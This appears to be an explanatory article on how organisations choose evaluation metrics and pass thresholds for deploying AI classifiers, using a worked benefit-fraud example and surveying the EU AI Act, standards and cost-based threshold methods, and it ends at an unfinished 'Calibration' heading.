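# Choosing evaluation metrics and pass thresholds for AI systems, and how thresholds get gamed

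## Metrics, thresholds and the decision to deploy

An evaluation metric is a number, computed from test results, that stands for one aspect of how well or how fairly an AI system works. A pass threshold is the value the metric must reach before an organisation may deploy the system on real cases. A hospital needs both before it lets software read scans, as does a welfare office before it lets software screen claims. People must choose the metric and the threshold, and their choices depend on which errors they are willing to accept.

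*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU AI Act's demand for an "appropriate level of accuracy" and breaks the problem into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. It treats the threshold as the most evident value judgement of the four, because whoever sets it decides how much harm is tolerable. Whoever sets the threshold can usually also change it. Threshold gaming means passing by changing the threshold, the metric, the test or the scope of use, without a matching improvement in the system.

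### A worked example: screening benefit claims

Suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that have the property the office is looking for, is 2%. The office's tool flags 500 claims as suspicious for an investigator to review. To test the tool, staff check all 10,000 claims by hand and find that 150 of the 500 flagged claims are fraudulent. The tool therefore flagged 350 legitimate claims, missed 50 fraudulent ones, and correctly left 9,450 unflagged.

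| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 (true positives) | 350 (false positives) | 500 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 9,450 (true negatives) | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the tool flagged the claim. Four common metrics come straight out of these cells:

- Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds: 150 / 200 = 75%.
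- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 150 / 500 = 30%.
- The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that the system wrongly flags: 350 / 9,800 = 3.6%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right: (150 + 9,450) / 10,000 = 96%.

Precision and the false positive rate both reflect the same 350 honest people who were flagged. A false positive rate of 3.6% makes the tool sound careful, but a precision of 30% means that seven out of ten people under investigation did nothing wrong. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because the base rate of fraud is low. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are fraudulent claims. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent and the tool kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would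 flag 1,500 claims correctly and about 286 wrongly, and its precision would be 84%. A precision figure from one population is therefore a poor guide to precision in another with a different base rate.

Accuracy is the least useful of the four metrics here. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about all 9,800 honest claims and score 98%, two points better than the real tool, while catching no fraud. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a medical example, a skin cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no" could score about as well. They list fraud detection among the other fields with the same imbalance. Accuracy also gives a missed fraud and a wrongly suspected claimant the same weight, which few welfare offices would choose.

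### Operating thresholds and pass thresholds

Most tools of this kind give each case a score, say from 0 to 100, and somebody has to set the operating threshold, which is the score above which a claim goes to an investigator. The pass threshold is a requirement on the test result, for example that recall must be at least 80%. People tend to say "threshold" for both, which is unfortunate because moving the operating threshold can change whether the system reaches the pass threshold.

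Suppose the figures above come from an operating threshold of 70. The same tool, with the same scores on the same claims, might give these results at other settings:

| Operating threshold | Claims flagged | Fraudulent | Honest | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 70 | 500 | 150 | 350 | 75% | 30% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 1,200 | 180 | 1,020 | 90% | 15% | 10.4% |

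If the office requires a recall of 80%, the tool fails at a cutoff of 70 and passes comfortably at 50, although the tool itself hasn't improved. The lower cutoff puts 670 more honest claimants under investigation and gives investigators 700 more files to read. That might be reasonable if fraud is costly and an investigation is quick and harmless. But a pass threshold based only on recall ignores these extra investigations, and even a tool that flagged all 10,000 claims would pass with perfect recall.

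If precision must also be at least 30%, none of the three settings passes. Lowering the setting slightly below 70 is unlikely to help. To reach 80% recall, the tool must find 160 frauds, and at 30% precision it can flag at most 533 claims. The 33 claims scoring just below 70 would therefore have to include ten frauds, nearly one in three, but only one in six of the claims scoring between 70 and 85 was fraudulent. The developers will probably have to make the tool better at ranking claims, or someone will have to relax a requirement.

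A test result applies to a system only at the operating threshold the testers used. If a manager changes the threshold after launch, the office is running an untested configuration, even though the software is the same.

### Who decides, and what they can decide

An AI governance programme is the set of policies, roles and approvals an organisation uses to control the AI it builds or buys. Published frameworks differ on the details of how to decide on deployment, but they broadly agree on how to divide the work.

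A UK government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, has project teams write down target values, such as the required precision and recall, at the planning stage, before they gather data. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), an evaluation method piloted at a global bank, calls for agreement on these values from the business owner who wants the tool, the model owner who answers for it, and the "second-line" risk function, meaning staff outside the business unit who check the risks it takes. In the welfare office, the head of fraud operations might ask for 80% recall, and the risk officer would ask about the effect on honest claimants. All three parties settle the figure before anyone sees results, and any later change is recorded as a deviation. Ali and colleagues write that internal teams often set thresholds after the fact, but they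 don't count how often, so this is best read as an informed complaint. The US standards agency NIST, in the *Measure* part of its playbook for managing AI risk, suggests that organisations also document the metrics they considered but did not use. This takes little effort and is useful because a metric the team dropped may be one the system was failing.

Someone other than the developers should test the system. *Statement 26*, in the *Evaluate* chapter of the Australian Government's AI technical standard, requires "a degree of independence" between developers and testers, and formal test data that differ from the data used in development. The chapter reserves the term "formal testing" for the phase in which the system has a fixed version and the results decide whether it goes into production. US bank supervisors ask for more. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*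 (2026) describes "effective challenge" by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get things changed. The guidance is non-binding and excludes generative and agentic AI. Standing is probably the hardest condition to meet, because a tester who works for the manager running the launch can find a fault and report it accurately but still have no way to stop the release.

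Testers recommend whether to deploy, and someone more senior makes the decision. In the UK framework, the senior responsible owner or a governance board gives approval, which is recorded in minutes or a signed form. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), a guide for developers of medical AI, calls for a formal, documented meeting that includes leaders with the authority to weigh the algorithm's risks against business needs. In a small company, the same few people may propose the threshold, build the system and approve it, which leaves the written record as the main safeguard.

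The signatory has roughly four options. The simplest is to deploy, because the system has met every requirement.

Another option is to deploy with conditions. Ali and colleagues set two thresholds for each metric, a minimum below which the organisation rejects the system and a higher target at which it may use the system widely without extra controls. A system that scores between the two goes live with closer review or a narrower scope, and with a commitment to reach the target by a set date. If the minimum recall were 70% and the target 80%, the benefit-claims tool, at 75%, would fall between them, and the office might run it in one region with a second officer reading each flagged file. Every metric has to meet its own threshold, so a strong result on one cannot make up for a failure on another.

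In the bank's pilot, two language models drafted sections of credit memos, and a further step checked the drafts against the bank's credit policy. The target for that step's recall was above 80%. The version using Meta's Llama 4 scored 95%. The version using Google's Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80%, which put it in the conditional zone, although it did better than Llama 4 on every other gated metric. Ali and colleagues call the distinction meaningless without a margin of error, and the pilot's sample sizes were not recorded. They recommend grading more items, which seems right, and better than arguing over whether exactly 80% meets the target.

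The organisation can also send the system back for repair and another test. If the work is not good enough, the SAFE-AI guide advises the team to "create updated metrics" and begin another round of assessment. This advice deserves some caution, because a new metric can let a failed system pass unchanged. Sometimes the old metric did measure the wrong thing, but someone who sees only the final scorecard cannot tell the two cases apart.

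Finally, the organisation can abandon the project. NIST's *Manage*, another part of the playbook, notes that AI may not be the right solution to a given task, and calls for an explicit decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* gives the usual wordings of a tester's recommendation as proceed, proceed with a few conditions, or rework, but does not include stopping. This may be an oversight, but a board that chooses from such a list will find it easier to order another round of repairs than to end the project.

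Some organisations allow official exemptions. US federal agencies can waive the government's minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, but they must track each waiver, report it to the White House budget office and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An advantage of a public waiver over a quietly lowered threshold is that the failure stays on the record.

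### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in an article on monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later phrased the idea in its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it is supposed to detect. That correlation weakens when developers train on data that include the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' tastes.

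Strathern's wording is a little too strong, since some measures remain good after they become targets. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) express the true goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the measure and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They consider only cases where M exceeds some value m, and examine whether G and M stay correlated as m rises. Under a "weak" Goodhart's law, pushing M ever higher becomes useless for the goal, and under a "strong" one it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of ξ, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Roughly, if they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from cases where the measure badly overstates the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work and defines a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the measure stays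 informative and the goal rises to its maximum as the measure does. So a measure made into a target tends to stop measuring well, and how soon depends on the measure. In the welfare office, raising recall from 50% to 75% probably serves the public, but raising it to 100% might mean investigating nearly everyone.

A pass/fail line gives people an extra reason to focus on cases just below it. On a sliding scale, every point of improvement has some value. With a line at 80%, going from 79% to 80% gets the system launched, while going from 60% to 70% or from 80% to 90% makes no difference to the decision. When the number of GCSE exams passed at grade C became a measure of British schools, schools concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D. The benefit-claims tool, at 75%, is ten frauds short of its line. Its developers could retrain it on better data, which may take months and may not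 work. It would be quicker to lower the operating threshold, leave the hardest claims out of the test, or ask the head of operations whether 75% would do.

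## What laws and standards require, and what they leave to the organisation

Whether the welfare office could lawfully take any of those shortcuts depends mostly on where it is. In the European Union, the AI Act will require the tool's maker to set a threshold before testing and keep a record of the results. A US federal agency must also test such a tool before using it, but under looser rules. None of the main AI laws and standards sets a minimum recall for the tool.

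### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as MRI scanners, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which cover parts of education, law enforcement and public services. A tool that screens benefit claims would very likely be on the list. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the law directly requires only high-risk systems to be accurate. General-purpose models come under separate rules and a code of practice.

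Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. An office that builds its own tool is therefore a provider, while one that buys a tool is a "deployer" and has to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the tool performs.

Article 9(8) requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring pre-specification, which means recording the metric, the threshold and the method of analysis before anyone sees results. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold. A sensible reading would allow for chance in the test, as in "recall of at least 80%, with 95% confidence", but a provider might take it to mean any minimum percentage. "Prior"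 presumably means before the test, so a team might comply with the wording but defeat its purpose by running informal trials, learning that its tool finds 75% of frauds, writing down a threshold of 75% and then holding the official test.

Article 15 requires a system to maintain an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life. The European Commission has described accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was built for, so recall or precision may serve as the measure, not only the share of cases the system gets right. The provider must judge the level in light of the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and declare the level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. A welfare office choosing a tool should be able to read there that its recall is 75%, but would find the 30% precision only if the provider considered precision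 relevant.

Annex IV sets out the technical documentation behind that declaration. Among other things, the provider must:

- describe the test procedures, data and metrics, and include test reports that the people responsible have signed and dated;
- state the overall level of accuracy it expects, and the accuracy for specific groups on whom people will use the system;
- explain why its metrics are appropriate for this system;
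- describe how it will monitor performance after release.

If the benefit-claims tool worked much worse for foreign-born claimants than for others, the duty to report on groups would require the provider to say so in the file, although the Act sets no maximum difference. The Annex does not explicitly require the provider to state when it chose its threshold, so an inspector could confirm the date of the test from the signed report and still be unable to tell whether the threshold was chosen before the test.

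Providers may assess themselves for most uses in Annex III, so an outsider might not look at the file before launch. National authorities can check afterwards and fine a company up to €15 million, or 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

### When the duties start

None of these duties applied to high-risk systems as of early December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

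If a provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it may keep supplying that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare offices, the 2024 Act also set a final compliance deadline of 2 August 2030.

It is unclear how this applies to operating thresholds. Suppose the office lowers its cutoff from 70 to 50 in 2028 without changing the software. That puts 670 more honest people under investigation, which is a bigger effect than most software updates have. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the design has changed.

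### The accuracy standard and its new number

EU product laws usually state a broad requirement and leave the technical detail to "harmonised standards", which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has listed it in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

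The standards for accuracy are not yet in place. In its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked for standards on accuracy and robustness by 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the request. It had made an earlier request in 2023, and the work was already running late. Robustness means, roughly, that a system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change.

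The official listings are now inconsistent about prEN 18229-2, the draft that was to cover both. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, gives its subject as transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry from Germany's standards institute, DIN, keeps the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency. On 4 August 2026 DIN recorded the start of a new project on accuracy alone, prEN 18229-4, and it has a matching entry for robustness, prEN 18229-5. It looks as though the accuracy work moved from Part 2 to Part 4, so guidance from before the summer of 2026 that points readers to Part 2 is probably out of date. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves very little time for a project that began in August.

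The new standard may not settle much about pass thresholds when it is published. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the planned content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, "not specific to any particular sector", so the standard is unlikely to specify, for example, how much benefit fraud a tool should catch.

Other standards in the series are further along, and they concentrate on process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard supporting the Act, on providers' quality management. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A draft on risk management went to national standards bodies for comment in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Providers would establish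 "objective criteria for risk acceptability", according to the summary in *AI Risk Management* from ELOT, the Greek standards body. The provider would decide which risks it accepts and would have to document them.

### What the Spanish supervisor advises

In the meantime, providers can use a guide that Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), wrote with participants in a pilot scheme for the Act. It isn't binding, but it's more practical than the Act. The guide advises providers to choose metrics that fit the system's purpose and capture the risks they found in their own risk analysis. They should set minimum levels beforehand and keep the system above them throughout its life. If a provider can't guarantee the minimum, the system needs a way to alert a person that it requires supervision.

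Much of the guide is about measuring performance honestly. It says developers should not tune a model on its test data, because that inflates the score. They should compare the model with a simple baseline, such as a program that always gives the most common answer, and with stronger alternatives. They should use a statistical significance test to check whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. AESIA also wants the documentation to explain any decision thresholds and the reasons for their values, which would make a later change to an operating threshold easier to spot.

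One of its worked examples is a system that classifies reports made to the authorities as true or false. The provider identifies the risk that the system will classify a true report as false, so that the person who made it doesn't get proper treatment. The provider selects the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, as its metric. AUC is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

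AUC is a reasonable way to compare models, but a poor measure of the risk of rejecting true complaints. It summarises performance across all possible operating thresholds, so it can't show how many true complaints the system would reject at the threshold in use. The fictional provider partly makes up for this by also reporting a table of correct and incorrect decisions. The example doesn't settle how far above 0.5 the AUC needs to be.

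### International standards and US rules

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and sets out a rough order of work. An organisation first describes the system's context and decides how much risk it will tolerate, and can then make an initial go/no-go decision. Next it measures performance under conditions similar to real use. Finally it decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. This order favours limits set in advance, because the organisation sets its risk tolerance before it measures anything, but NIST explicitly declines to prescribe what that tolerance should be.

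ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Compliance is voluntary, but outside auditors can certify it and a customer can demand a certificate. One of the standard's controls calls for the organisation to define how it will verify and validate a system and which criteria it will use. An auditor could therefore ask to see a threshold, but the standard gives no figure to compare it with. Certification also does not bring a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

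ISO/IEC TS 4213 is narrower and deals with measuring the performance of classification systems, which sort cases into categories. AESIA cites it for several of its rules on fair comparison. Its successor, still in development, will extend to other tasks, such as recommendation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find that both TS 4213 and NIST's guidance favour procedure over detailed advice on acceptable levels of performance.

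The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) binds US federal agencies. Before using "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning AI that serves as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If a vendor won't reveal the model or its data, the agency can query the model and examine its answers, or give the vendor test cases to run. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that includes an independent review. The memorandum does not explicitly require agencies to set a pass threshold before testing, so an agency could comply by testing carefully and deciding afterwards whether the results were good enough.

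US bank supervisors' non-binding guidance on model risk calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed, objective people. It leaves each bank to decide what performance is good enough.

| Document | Binding? | Threshold set in advance? | Required level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | "Appropriate" |
| prEN 18229-4 | No, and still a draft | Not yet known | Unlikely |
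| AESIA's guide | No | Yes | None |
| NIST framework | No | In effect, through risk tolerance | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract demands it | Yes, as test criteria | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | No | Deals with measurement only | None |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | Not explicitly | None |
| US bank guidance | No | Left to the bank | None |

### Four choices that standards are unlikely to settle

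The empty last column is consistent with the argument by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues that each of the four choices in an accuracy assessment is partly a value judgement, including those that look purely technical.

Choosing a metric involves a view about harm. A developer could, for example, treat each missed melanoma as being as bad as 20 false alarms. But to set any such figure, the developer has to assume that a patient's death and a wasted appointment belong on the same scale, which some people reject on ethical grounds.

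Balancing several metrics raises the same problem in a less visible form. Developers often combine precision and recall into an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β expresses how much more recall matters than precision. For the benefit-claims tool, the results are:

| Operating threshold | Precision | Recall | F-score, β = 1 | F-score, β = 2 | F-score, β = 4 |
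|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 30% | 75% | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 15% | 90% | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The best setting is 85 when β is 1, 70 when β is 2 and, by a small margin, 50 when β is 4. Whoever picks β in effect decides whether 100 or 1,020 honest people are investigated, and an outsider who sees only the final score would struggle to work that out. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the metrics separately. Someone still has to judge where to set the threshold for each metric, but others can see that judgement.

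The third choice is how to measure. A test set should resemble the people on whom the system will be used, but it can't match them in every respect. The welfare office's test contains 200 frauds. Splitting them by sex, two age bands, two types of benefit and whether the claimant was born abroad gives 16 groups with an average of about 12 frauds each. That is too few for a reliable recall figure, so somebody has to decide which groups matter most. In AESIA's example about false reports, the provider collects complaints from each territory in equal proportion, to keep population size from biasing the data. If that means equal numbers, a complaint from a small region counts for more in the overall score than one from a large region. That may be fair to small regions, but the score no longer measures how well the system works for the average complainant.

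The acceptance threshold depends on all of these and on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare two melanoma detectors, one that replaces check-ups by dermatologists and one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. They think the first should outperform the dermatologists, while lower performance might be enough for the second.

They doubt that standards will resolve this, mainly because European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and experts in most fields have not agreed on acceptable error rates. They made this prediction before the accuracy project got its new number. The process-based standards that have appeared since fit it well, but the text of prEN 18229-4 will test it more directly.

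### Should the law name a number?

There is a good case for not fixing the pass level in law. Precision, for example, depends partly on how common fraud is. The benefit-claims tool's precision would rise from 30% to 84% if fraud were ten times as common, even with the same recall and false positive rate. A law requiring 50% precision would therefore ban the tool in one office and allow it in another where fraud was that much more common. A fixed minimum would also go out of date as the technology improved, and it would give developers a target but little reason to exceed it.

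The drawback is that a provider can choose a level its system already meets. Suppose a vendor knows that its fraud detection tool has a recall of 75%. It declares 75% in the instructions and calls this appropriate because fraud is fifteen times as common among flagged claims as among all claims, which is true. Its paperwork could be complete. An authority that thought 75% too low would have no figure from any law or standard to support its case.

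The Act limits this somewhat by requiring providers to take account of the state of the art. A vendor would find 75% hard to defend if rival tools reached 85% on similar claims with no more false alarms. Showing this requires comparable results, though, and welfare agencies are unlikely to publish many. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could help, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

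Numerical thresholds are easier to set for a narrow use. US regulators have long applied a four-fifths rule to differences between groups in hiring, and trials of diagnostic devices commonly state the required performance in advance. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes the related point that robustness depends on what must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. It proposes several layers of standards, so that more specific documents can add the context that general ones lack.

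A layer for benefit-fraud tools could be useful without setting a minimum recall. It could specify the metrics, describe the claims to test on, and require a comparison with the cases that staff select themselves. The vendor could still choose 75% as its recall threshold, but it would have to report the caseworkers' result next to it.

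## Choosing performance metrics from the harm errors do

Comparing the tool with caseworkers only helps if the metric reflects what the office cares about. On recall alone, whichever of the two flagged more people would probably score higher. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) says researchers too often choose a metric because others in their field use it. The paper ranks four classification methods on two public datasets by ten metrics, and shows that the order can change radically from one metric to another.

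It is safer to work from the decision to the metric:

1. Name the decision that the system feeds.
2. List the ways in which the system can get it wrong.
3. For each error, write down who bears it and how bad it is for them.
4. Choose metrics that count those errors, weighted by the harm.

People easily skip the first step, which is to define what the tool is for. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, treats a vague purpose as a red flag. A tool that "predicts deterioration" isn't ready for a ward until someone can explain what staff should do differently when it raises an alert, such as ordering more tests or moving the patient.

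Suppose a flag in the welfare office opens an investigation and suspends the claimant's payments until it ends. A wrongly flagged claimant might be unable to pay the rent, and an investigator loses a few hours. When the tool fails to flag a fraud, the public loses money. If a flag led only to a phone call, false alarms would do much less harm, and the office could reasonably run the same tool at a lower cutoff.

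The choice of metric also depends on whether cases compete for a fixed number of places. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to sort metrics. If investigators can read exactly 500 files, the office wants the tool that puts the most frauds among its 500 highest-scoring claims. Precision and recall within those 500 then rank any set of tools in the same order. If the office can investigate every claim that deserves investigation, it has to weigh the two errors against each other.

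AESIA illustrates competing cases with a fictional provider whose system ranks employees for promotion. The provider chooses discounted cumulative gain, a metric that gives more credit for placing strong candidates near the top of the list. That suits a shortlist, but the metric doesn't count the qualified people a company passes over once it decides where the list ends.

Overall metrics don't identify the individuals who bear the errors. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases. An honest claimant might be investigated under one model but not under a similarly accurate one the office could have bought. They suggest that providers train several comparable models, measure how often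 these disagree about each person, and tell the deployer which cases the models disagree on so that a human can review them.

### What the usual metrics leave out

Accuracy is still the default metric. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that more than half of those at the two general machine-learning and fairness venues reported accuracy. They point out that accuracy weights all errors equally, so using it in criminal sentencing would mean counting a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

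Accuracy can mislead even when true cases are common. Hand and colleagues imagine a disease for which every patient, whatever their symptoms, has a 45% to 49% chance of being sick. The most accurate policy is to declare everyone healthy, which is right more than half the time but finds no sick people.

The F-score avoids some of this by combining precision and recall, but it ignores true negatives, the honest claims that the tool correctly leaves alone. In *F*, a paper on interpreting the F-score, Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) consider this acceptable in fraud detection, where the number of unflagged legitimate cases may be huge and uninteresting, but less suitable for medical diagnosis, where correctly clearing a healthy patient can matter. Ignoring true negatives also makes the score depend on which class the developer calls "positive". At a cutoff of 70, the benefit-claims tool has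 an F-score of 0.43 for finding fraud. If the developer relabels honest claims as the positive class, the same decisions score 0.98.

The F-score's weighting of errors is harder to see. With β = 1, the score for this tool is twice the number of frauds found, divided by the number of claims flagged plus 200 (the total number of frauds). Flagging one more claim adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, and adds 2 to the top if the claim is fraudulent. The score therefore rises only if the claim's probability of fraud is more than half the current score. At a cutoff of 85, where the score is 0.50, that probability must exceed 25%, which treats a missed fraud as three times as bad as a false flag. For a better tool with a score of 0.80, it must exceed 40%, and a missed fraud counts as one and a half false flags. The relative weight of the two errors thus depends on how good the tool is, which is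 hard to justify to a claimant or a taxpayer.

AUC covers every operating threshold, including many that nobody would use. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, from 0% to 100%. At a false positive rate of 10%, the office would already be investigating 980 honest people, and nine-tenths of the curve's width lies beyond that point. A developer could raise the AUC considerably by better ranking claims that nobody would investigate. Flores and colleagues, citing the statistician David Hand, add that AUC in effect averages over thresholds drawn from the model's own scores, so the weight given to each kind of error depends on the model.

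Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that AUC can be deceptive when one class is very rare. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They argue that AUC measures ranking correctly even when the condition is rare, and that critics blame it for not measuring the harm errors do, which it was never meant to measure. But they also hold that no AUC value, however high, shows that a model is useful. AUC is therefore reasonable to report but a poor choice for a pass threshold.

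### From costs to an operating threshold

A more direct approach is to put the costs into the decision itself. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of wrongly flagging an honest claim, and C_FN the cost of missing a fraud. If the office flags the claim, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

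(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the lowest probability at which the office should flag a claim:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a false flag, p* is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The office should investigate any claim with at least a 10% chance of being fraudulent, even though most such claims may well be honest. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to express them in money.

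Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version that also includes the cost of correct decisions, and warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. For example, a cost table published with a German credit dataset assigns a bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash flow whoever the applicant is, so both refusals should have the same cost. The table counts the missed profit of 1 as a cost but doesn't count the same profit as a gain when the bank earns it.

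The welfare office could make a similar mistake with staff time, because an investigation takes time whether or not the claim is fraudulent. Suppose that an investigation costs €200, that the office values the harm to an honest claimant of a month of suspended payments at €100, and that an undetected fraud costs €2,900. C_FP is then €300. C_FN is €2,700, because catching the fraud would have cost €200, so the ratio is nine to one. The €100 is by far the least certain of these numbers. If the office valued that harm at €700, the ratio would fall to three to one and p* would rise to 0.25.

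When people can't agree on how harmful each kind of error is, it may be easier to ask at what level of risk they would act, and infer the relative harms from that threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

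### Net benefit

The same ratio can turn a test result into a single figure. Net benefit is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus the share that are false positives after converting these into the same unit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

TP and FP are the number of true and false positives, and n is the number of cases. With p* = 0.1, the last term is 1/9, so nine false flags cancel out one detected fraud. At a cutoff of 70, the benefit-claims tool scores 0.015 − 0.035 × 1/9, or about 0.011. That makes it as valuable as a tool that found 111 frauds among the 10,000 claims and never flagged an honest person.

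The result needs a comparison with what the office could do without a tool. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everybody has one of −0.089. The tool beats both, which accuracy would not have shown. Here is how the three cutoffs compare when the office changes its view of a missed fraud:

| A missed fraud is as bad as | p* | Cutoff 85 | Cutoff 70 | Cutoff 50 | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
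| 3 false flags | 0.25 | **0.0067** | 0.0033 | −0.016 | −0.307 |
| 9 false flags | 0.10 | 0.0089 | **0.0111** | 0.0067 | −0.089 |
| 30 false flags | 0.03 | 0.0097 | 0.0138 | **0.0146** | −0.013 |

A different cutoff is best in each row. Lowering the cutoff from 85 to 70 flags 50 more frauds and 250 more honest claimants, or five for each fraud, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fraud is worse than five false flags. Going from 70 to 50 flags about 22 more honest claimants for each additional fraud. The office therefore doesn't need an exact ratio. If everyone involved agrees that it lies between 6 and 20, a cutoff of 70 is the best of the three.

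Decision curve analysis applies the same idea to medical models by plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate it with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and can help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon would accept up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations per malignant tumour, and at 40%, at most three for every two. In a test on 894 women, the model did better throughout this range than performing advanced surgery on everyone or on no one.

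A developer who has to choose a model before anyone knows how much harm each kind of error does can use the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and lower is better. Flores and colleagues explain that it equals the average harm from errors over all values of p* from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Critics have objected that this includes values no clinician would consider, so Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

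### Calibration

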